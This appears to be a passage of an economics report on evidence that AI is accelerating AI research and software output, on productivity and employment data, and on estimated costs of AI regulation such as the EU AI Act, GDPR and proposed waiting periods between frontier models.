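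METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence that AI is also speeding up AI research. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. They estimated that a combined benchmark score for Anthropic's Claude models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

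The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

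Even so, the acceleration surprised specialists. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Any economic forecast based on AI's pace in 2023 or 2024 probably contains a condition error in the opposite direction from the tariff forecasts, because AI turned out more capable than most economists assumed.

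Doubling the benchmark's growth does not double the economic gain, though. If each year of progress cuts task times by another 8%, three years would raise Acemoglu's labour saving from 27% to 43%. His ten-year estimate would rise from 0.66% to about 1.1%, which is still small. The share of tasks that firms automate could change the result more.

Adoption is harder to measure than ability. Todd (2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*) uses the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. That revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, or about 15-fold over the two years, and in early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. Revenue is a useful guide because customers are paying for something, but it doesn't measure how many tasks AI has taken over or how much cheaper those tasks have become. In software, at least, some firms have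 automated far more than the 23% of exposed tasks they were assumed to automate in ten years.

Research at AI companies also gives a clue about bottlenecks. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, estimates how much faster researchers must be working. An AI model's capability depends on training compute and on better methods. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Better methods require labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the elasticity between them is 1, labour must speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods, or about six to nine times. Finding ideas faster also uses them up faster, so Cotra suggests a current labour speed-up of about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about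 twelvefold.

The same calculation would fail at a lower elasticity, such as 0.5, because with equal shares even unlimited labour could only double the rate at which methods improve. If METR's estimate is right, either labour can replace experiments more easily than that, or labour matters more than experiments, or AI helps researchers learn more from each experiment. Any of these would weaken the case for strict bottlenecks in AI research, but would not prove that the rest of the economy is equally flexible.

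The evidence from code is similarly ambiguous. Thomas Kwa of METR has analysed what Anthropic's growing code output implies for its research speed. A reader commenting on his post considered a strict bottleneck, in which coding used to take half of researchers' time and they waste no code. Researchers could then at most double their code output, however fast AI writes it. A much larger increase would mean either that the bottleneck is less strict or that much of the extra code is worth little.

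### From more code to more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested how much of AI's effect on individual tasks reaches the final product. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work alone, and the table shows the combined effect of adopting all of them.

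| Measure | Level after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows. In four large app marketplaces, they also found more new apps but no increase in how much people used them during their first three months. The new apps may be worse, or people may need longer to find them.

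This fits task arithmetic quite well, although it is sometimes taken as evidence against it. Developers who complete 2.8 times as many commits in the same time need 64% less time for each. If that work used to take a third of a developer's time and the rest cannot be sped up, total output should rise by about 27%, close to the 30% increase in releases. The study does not report that share, so this is only a consistency check. But it shows that the error is treating a gain on one task as a gain for a whole industry, which Acemoglu's calculation avoids.

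The comparison could overstate the tools' effect, because people may adopt a tool when they are about to get busier anyway. However, adopters and their matches had followed similar trends beforehand, and the same method gave reassuring results for coding tools without AI. The data also leave out most of the software that firms write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

One firm's experience suggests that some bottlenecks are organizational. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues, studies the firm, which ordered its developers to double their output using AI. Pull requests per developer did double, and the share later reversed did not rise. AI wrote about 90% of the requests. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

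The firm kept up partly by having people review less. The share of pull requests with at least one human reviewer fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reviewers also approved about twice as many changes without comment. In the model's terms, the firm automated part of its weak link. Whether that was a good idea depends on mistakes that may take years to surface, and He and colleagues measured pull requests, not the value of the software to customers.

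An elasticity measured in a firm's first months with a new tool may be too low for a ten-year forecast. German industry as a whole probably adapted to the gas shortage more easily than its individual plants did.

### Productivity and jobs

If AI were already transforming the whole economy, output per hour of work should be rising unusually fast. In the United States it rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the average since the Second World War and somewhat above the roughly 1.5% a year between the financial crisis and the pandemic. In the third quarter alone, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, but by only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

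The latest annual figure for productivity growth is 0.6 points above a baseline of 1.5%. That gap is far more than Acemoglu's projection of 0.07 points and less than half of Goldman Sachs's 1.5, but one year of data is not enough to tell which projection is closer. Productivity growth often changes by a percentage point or more from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to new technology. Building data centres also raises output per hour by adding capital, even if AI has not made firms more efficient.

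Suppose these ordinary swings have a standard deviation of one percentage point and are independent from year to year. A lasting gain of 1.5 points would then be distinguishable from them after about two years, but a gain of 0.5 points would take 16 years. Economists could therefore soon use official statistics to confirm or rule out a large effect, but they may spend most of the ten-year forecast period unable to tell whether one of the smaller projections is right.

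Employment figures have a similar problem. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would imply. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

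The fall is real, but the rest of the estimate depends on what would have happened otherwise. The pre-pandemic trend is a weak counterfactual because it assumes white-collar employment would have kept growing as it did when interest rates were very low. Technology companies also hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, so some of the later weakness may be a correction. The decline began in 2023, well before AI agents could complete long tasks on their own. AI could still explain a growing part of it, and layoff figures don't include people whom firms never hire.

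Studies that compare occupations provide more direct evidence, but their findings conflict. Karger and colleagues cite one by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to others. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not closely linked to whether firms had adopted AI. If AI were the cause, one would expect employment to have fallen most at the firms using it.

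These comparisons have the missing intercept problem too. A firm that saves money by hiring fewer junior analysts may lower its prices, and its customers may spend the savings on something that employs other people. The relative decline would then overstate total job losses. But if the young people who can't find office work compete for other jobs and push down wages there, the comparison could understate the harm.

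### Whether tariffs and Brexit are a fair comparison

The strongest reason to apply the record of policy forecasts to AI is that economists use much the same tools for both. Acemoglu's multiplication closely resembles the formula for estimating the effect of losing Russian gas, and in both cases the elasticity of substitution determines how large the loss or gain can become. The errors have also been similar. Forecasters assumed the wrong tariff rates in 2025, and economists writing in 2023 and 2024 misjudged what AI would soon be able to do.

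The North American trade models could not predict growth in barely traded goods, and task arithmetic has the same weakness because it multiplies existing tasks by their cost savings. A service that nobody provides today because it would take too much labour has no weight in the calculation, however cheap AI makes it. If AI creates many such services, the low projections could be too low even if every input is right.

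The Treasury forecast a recession after a Brexit vote because it assumed that households and firms would react at once to a plausible long-run loss. Some warnings about AI similarly assume that long-run effects will arrive quickly. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20% within five years. That claim requires forecasts of AI's abilities, how fast firms adopt it and how slowly displaced workers find other jobs. Evidence that AI can do the work supports only the first of these. But a calm labour market in 2026 is also weak evidence about 2035, just as the absence of a recession after the referendum was weak evidence about the long-run cost of Brexit.

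The first objection to the comparison is that the policy shocks were much smaller. The US tariffs of 2025 and the German gas shortage each cost at most a few per cent of GDP. Labour earns more than half of national income, and the growth models simulate what happens when machines can replace nearly all labour. Economists estimated the models' elasticities from much smaller changes, so even a perfect forecasting record on tariffs would be little evidence that the same elasticities hold when AI does 90% of the work.

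The size of an AI shock can also depend on the economy's response to it, because AI may speed up AI research and income from AI may pay for more computing power. A tariff, by contrast, does not rise automatically when imports fall, though a government might change it. The feedback from AI makes the split between condition error and response error much less clear. For example, a forecaster who slightly underestimates how much AI helps researchers in one year will have the wrong starting point for every later year.

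There will be few good counterfactuals for measuring AI's effect on output. AI companies sell to most of the world, so a synthetic control would have to be built from countries that AI also affects. Firms that avoid AI are a poor comparison group too, because they compete with firms that use it.

How much these objections matter depends on how much AI automates. When AI automates 20% of spending, the production function gives output of between 1.08 and 1.6 times its old level across the three cases in the table. Evidence on how firms adapted to tariffs or gas shortages can help narrow that range, so the record is a reasonable guide to AI as a tool that cuts costs. When AI automates 90%, output is anywhere from 2.2 to 10 times its old level before anyone changes jobs. The record is a poor guide to AI as a replacement for most workers, because no past policy shock is similar enough to help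 judge which figure is more plausible.

A change on that scale has happened once before, in farming. Roughly half of American workers were in farming around 1870, and fewer than 2% are today. Machines took over most of the work that people once did, yet output per person kept growing at about 2% a year. This supports economists who expect bottlenecks to hold growth down, because spending and workers moved to services that were harder to automate. But the change took more than a century, and farm machines could not learn the jobs that farm workers moved into.

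## Projections of what AI regulation will cost

Most published estimates of what AI rules will cost cover paperwork, testing and legal advice, which together come to a tiny share of GDP. A rule could cost far more if it discouraged investment or slowed the spread of a useful technology, but most estimates either omit those effects or use an assumed figure for them. For older rules, regulators overestimated direct costs more often than they underestimated them. But studies of Europe's data protection law found large effects that direct cost estimates don't include.

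### From one firm's costs to GDP

Regulators usually start with a simple multiplication:

direct cost = firms covered × cost per firm × share of the work they do not already do

Suppose a rule covers 4,000 firms, full compliance costs each firm €170,000 a year, and the firms already do half of the required testing and record-keeping. The rule then adds €340 million a year in direct costs, or about 0.002% of GDP in a €15 trillion economy.

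If each of these firms invests €1 million a year in AI, the rule makes that investment 8.5% more expensive. If a 1% rise in cost lowers investment by 1%, the firms together invest €340 million less each year. With a return of 20% a year and no depreciation, annual output is €680 million lower after ten years, which is less than 0.005% of GDP.

But the rule could also slow AI adoption at other firms. If AI would have added 0.5 percentage points a year to growth and the rule removes a tenth of that, GDP would be 0.5% lower after ten years, a loss of €75 billion a year. This is over 100 times the effect of lower investment by the covered firms.

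Regulators can count firms from business registers and ask a sample of them about costs. They usually have to guess how much of the required work firms already do. They have even less evidence on how regulation will affect investment or adoption, although this can matter more than everything else in the calculation.

American agencies have long left these later steps out. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), three researchers at the Washington institute Resources for the Future, report that official estimates for environmental rules typically counted equipment and running costs but not disrupted production, discouraged investment, slower innovation or any new technologies that the rule encouraged. The researchers cite general equilibrium studies in which the long-run cost of regulation exceeds direct spending by 30 to 50%.

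### Predicted and actual costs

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared official forecasts with later assessments for 28 rules, mostly American rules on pollution and safety at work. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three.

Forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution removed were less biased. At the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the federal workplace safety agency, they were too high about as often as they were too low. Total costs were lower than forecast partly because the rules removed less pollution than expected, so the public also benefited less. For example, steelmakers spent far less than forecast on a 1976 rule for coke ovens, mainly because many did not fully comply.

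Some forecasts also started from the wrong baseline. The EPA's estimates for its sulphur dioxide rules left out about two million tons of reductions that railway deregulation and other unrelated changes would have caused anyway.

Firms also found cheaper ways to comply. Before the US government set a limit for the chemical hexachlorobenzene, analysts estimated that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. Farmers took precautions and had to destroy only three. Estimates of cost per unit were too high in seven of the eight cases where the rule used tradable permits or charges, which leave firms free to choose how to cut pollution. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) draws a similar lesson from the EPA's reappraisal of its mercury rule.

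Harrington and colleagues add that agencies often soften a rule just before adopting it without redoing the estimate, which produces a condition error. Agencies also sometimes publish the highest plausible cost instead of the most likely one. Industry has a stronger reason to complain about an estimate that is too low than most people have to correct one that is too high.

The tendency to overestimate costs looks weaker in later reviews. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) reports eight comparisons of forecast and actual costs for federal rules. Six forecasts were too high, two were too low, and none was accurate to within about 25%. But five of the six overestimates were for household appliance efficiency standards, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

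One of the two underestimates was very large. It concerned a federal rule that required fuel companies to blend growing amounts of biofuel into petrol and diesel. The EPA expected producers to develop advanced biofuels in time, but they did not. In 2013 the price of biofuel credits, which is an upper limit on the cost of complying, exceeded the EPA's cost estimate by as much as 1,400%.

Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, examined studies of 13 EPA rules and found that firms complied differently than expected in 10 of them. Carmakers, for instance, mostly changed their paint instead of installing expensive equipment to capture the fumes. Total costs could be compared for only three rules, and the forecast was too high for two and about right for one. Fraas and colleagues therefore draw no general conclusion about whether forecasts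 tend to be too high or too low. Two of the three authors work for the EPA, and the agency also helped pay for the study by Harrington and colleagues.

For AI, much depends on what a rule requires. Firms will probably find cheaper ways to keep records, as they did with car paint. A rule that requires developers to prove that a very capable model is safe is more like the biofuel rule, because nobody yet knows how to prove that reliably.

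### What studies of data protection found

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in the EU in May 2018, limits how companies collect and use personal data. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had predicted that replacing separate national laws with a single law would save businesses €2.3 billion a year. Later studies looked instead at investment, new products and the use of data.

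Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. In a 2018 working paper, they found that the weekly number of deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the amount raised in an average deal by 39.6%. These results cover only the first few months under the law. They may also overstate Europe's loss, because money that investors move from the EU to the United States counts twice, as a fall in EU investment and a rise in US investment.

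Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Using a model of supply and demand, the researchers estimated that users lost, in the long run, about a third of the benefit they would otherwise have got from apps. The drop in new apps is hard to dismiss, but the estimate of users' losses depends on how many of the missing apps would have become popular. Google was also changing its own app rules in those years, which could explain part of the decline.

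Mert Demirer and three colleagues studied the effects of the GDPR using records from a large cloud computing company. Two years after the law took effect, European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms and did 15% less computing. The researchers estimate that the GDPR had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data. If data makes up 2% of a firm's costs, that raises its total costs by 0.4%. Some of the reduction in stored data was intended, since firms that delete personal data they don't need can't lose it to hackers.

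These findings do not contradict the American reviews, which compared only direct costs. A regulator can overestimate the cost of compliance and still miss a larger loss from products that companies never launch. None of the three GDPR studies estimates the effect on GDP or puts a value on the extra privacy.

### The AI Act and the €31 billion dispute

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess students or help choose employees. The European Commission paid the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, to estimate the costs of its 2021 proposal for the Act. According to the legal information service DataGuidance, their *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) put the average annual cost at about €30,000 per AI product, or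 roughly 17% of the investment in it.

The Commission's assessment used lower figures. The cost table published with the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* gives €6,000 to €7,000 per application to meet the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 to check compliance. The 17% figure implies that an average product costs about €175,000, so these two items would add 5 to 8% to that cost. The board, which reviews the quality of the Commission's assessments, initially gave this one a negative opinion.

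*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) gave a much larger figure, claiming that the law would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies.

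*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021), a reply from the original study's team, says Mueller probably applied the study's 17% to all AI investment, although the study had assumed that only about 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. The 17% was also meant for a company that was not already doing any of the required work. A forecast of €31 billion at 17% implies total AI investment of about €182 billion over the five years. The table shows how the result changes with coverage.

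| Share of AI investment covered | Share of the work firms already do | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | €31 billion |
| 35% | none | €10.9 billion |
| 15% | none | €4.7 billion |
| 10% | none | €3.1 billion |
| 10% | half | €1.6 billion |
| 5% | none | €1.6 billion |

The 35% is Mueller's own estimate of the share of the economy in sectors with high-risk uses. CEPS considers even that too high, because the law covers particular applications, not whole sectors. The Commission expected between 5% and 15%.

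Mueller had a better case on quality management systems, the internal procedures that providers of high-risk AI must have. CEPS estimated that setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it costs €71,400 a year. Commission staff left out this cost because they believed most AI companies already had such a system, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). For a start-up without one, setting it up would cost more than the average AI product. The average cost of a rule can therefore look modest even if the rule keeps small firms out of a market.

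The claim about investment is weaker. If compliance raises the cost of AI by 17% and investment falls by almost 20%, each 1% of extra cost must reduce investment by more than 1%. If the rules covered 10% of AI investment, the same response would reduce total AI investment by about 2%.

Both sides also based their estimates on a draft of the law. The 2021 proposal had no separate requirements for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, but the EU added them during the negotiations. The European Commission also planned to have the power to extend the list of high-risk uses later. Neither 2021 estimate can therefore be a complete forecast of the final law's cost.

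DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, now estimates the cost of compliance at €3.3 billion a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. That is about half Mueller's annual average. It may still fit the low coverage that CEPS assumed, because companies spend much more on AI than they did in 2021.

Even €31 billion over five years is about 0.04% of the EU's GDP per year. A large economic cost would have to come from lost investment and slower adoption. There seems to be no serious estimate of the AI Act's effect on GDP. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* examines both the Commission's figures and Mueller's but leaves that question to later work.

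### The savings from simpler rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying several digital laws, including the AI Act. Eunews (2025) reports that simpler technical documentation for smaller companies should save at least €225 million a year, about 7% of DIGITALEUROPE's cost estimate for the whole AI Act. The Commission's presentation *Digital Omnibus* (2025) puts savings from the full package, which also changes data protection and cybersecurity rules, at €5 billion by 2029.

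An estimate of what removing a requirement will save depends on an estimate of what compliance would have cost, so it has the same weaknesses. If compliance would have cost half as much as forecast, removing the requirement saves only half as much as estimated. Companies also cannot recover what they have already spent on lawyers and software, and they may have to pay again to learn the new rules. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimates too simple and one-sided, and argues that some of the changes could make the law less certain. The think tank also warns that looser rules could strengthen the large foreign companies that already dominate these markets.

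In 2021 the Commission estimated that its own proposal would cost little, and in 2025 it estimated how much its simplification would save. It had an interest in finding low costs and large savings. That doesn't make either estimate wrong, but an independent one would be more convincing.

### State laws in the United States

In California, the projected cost of regulation depended heavily on how many businesses it covered. The state's privacy agency proposed rules for companies that use automated systems to make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. It estimated that the rules would cost businesses $834 million in the first year. In 2025 it narrowed the rules and cut the estimate to $143 million, mainly because about 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. Using the first figure for the narrower rules would be a condition error of almost $700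 million.

Supporters of a single federal law argue that companies would otherwise face 50 different sets of rules. The best-known figure for this argument is ITIF's 2022 estimate that separate state privacy laws could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years. The estimate assumes that states without a law will pass one, but about 30 still had no comprehensive privacy law several years later. Companies can also build one system that meets the strictest state's rules and use it everywhere, so the cost need not rise in proportion to the number of laws.

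There seems to be no independent estimate of how GDP would be affected by overriding state AI laws, or by laws aimed at the few largest developers, such as California's SB 53, which requires them to publish safety plans. The direct costs of laws like SB 53 must be tiny compared with the economy. Their main economic effect, if any, would be on how quickly companies develop better AI.

### What a wait between models would cost

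Some proposals from 2026 aim to slow AI development directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, opposes a general pause but calls for speed limits on AI that improves AI. He suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The restriction applies to research, so companies could presumably still sell the new model during the wait.

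No one seems to have published an estimate of what this would cost in GDP, but simple arithmetic gives a rough one. If AI adds 0.5 percentage points a year to growth and the wait delays all of those gains by a quarter of a year, GDP is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125% lower than it would have been for as long as the gains accumulate. In an economy of $30 trillion, that is $37.5 billion a year. Over ten years, the loss adds up to 1.25% of one year's GDP. If the gains eventually level off, the gap closes three months later.

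The cost is proportional to what AI contributes. If AI added 5 points a year, the same delay would make GDP 1.25% lower.

A 60-day wait for each new AI model could delay progress by more or less than 60 days, because the wait recurs with every model but researchers can keep working with the previous one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated repeated waits and found that they would delay superintelligence, meaning AI with abilities far beyond those of people, by 126 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

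At 0.5 points a year, these delays imply a GDP loss of about 0.15 to 0.2%. The two estimates are not independent, because both use the AI Futures Project's model, and Lifland works at that research group. The model covers AI's abilities, and firms may take much longer than a few months to make use of a new ability.

Suppose a 60-day wait slows later progress because nothing useful happens during it. If a new generation of AI normally takes a year, each would then take 425 days, and AI's contribution to annual growth would fall from 0.5 to 0.43 percentage points. GDP would be 0.7% lower after ten years, and the gap would keep growing. The total loss over the decade would be about 3.5% of one year's GDP, almost three times the loss from a single delay.

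Suppose the companies that wait provide half of AI's contribution to growth, and their rivals do not wait. If customers stay with the companies that wait, GDP is only about 0.06% lower. If customers switch to rivals with better models, they lose almost nothing, but the companies that wait lose profits. If those profits would have equalled 0.5% of GDP and a fifth of them go to foreign companies, national income falls by 0.1%, nearly as much as in the original example.

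The wait would also prevent less harm, because the rivals' models would keep improving as fast as before. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and that this probably requires an agreement with China.

**If the wait prevents an accident.** A delay could give developers time to find a dangerous flaw. The wait pays for itself if

reduction in the chance of an accident > cost of the wait ÷ cost of the accident

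The table shows the smallest reduction, in percentage points, that would justify the wait over ten years. The figures are undiscounted and include only lost output.

| Accident | Loss, as a share of one year's GDP | Needed if the wait costs 1.25% of a year's GDP | Needed if it costs 3.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP 1% lower for 1 year | 1% | cannot pay for itself | cannot pay for itself |
| GDP 5% lower for 2 years | 10% | 12.5 points | 35 points |
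| GDP 10% lower for 5 years | 50% | 2.5 points | 7 points |
| GDP 20% lower for 10 years | 200% | 0.6 points | 1.8 points |

Whether the 60-day wait is worthwhile depends on how likely a severe accident is and how much the wait would reduce that likelihood. Past data cannot settle either question. An estimate that leaves out accidents in effect assumes that the wait prevents none.

Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day wait by itself. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström 2026) calls this offer inadequate. Lifland estimates that 14-day waits throughout the period of rapid progress would delay white-collar automation by about four weeks, and Gould and Bostock find a 37-day delay to superintelligence. Either delay would lower GDP by about 0.04 to 0.05% in the original example.
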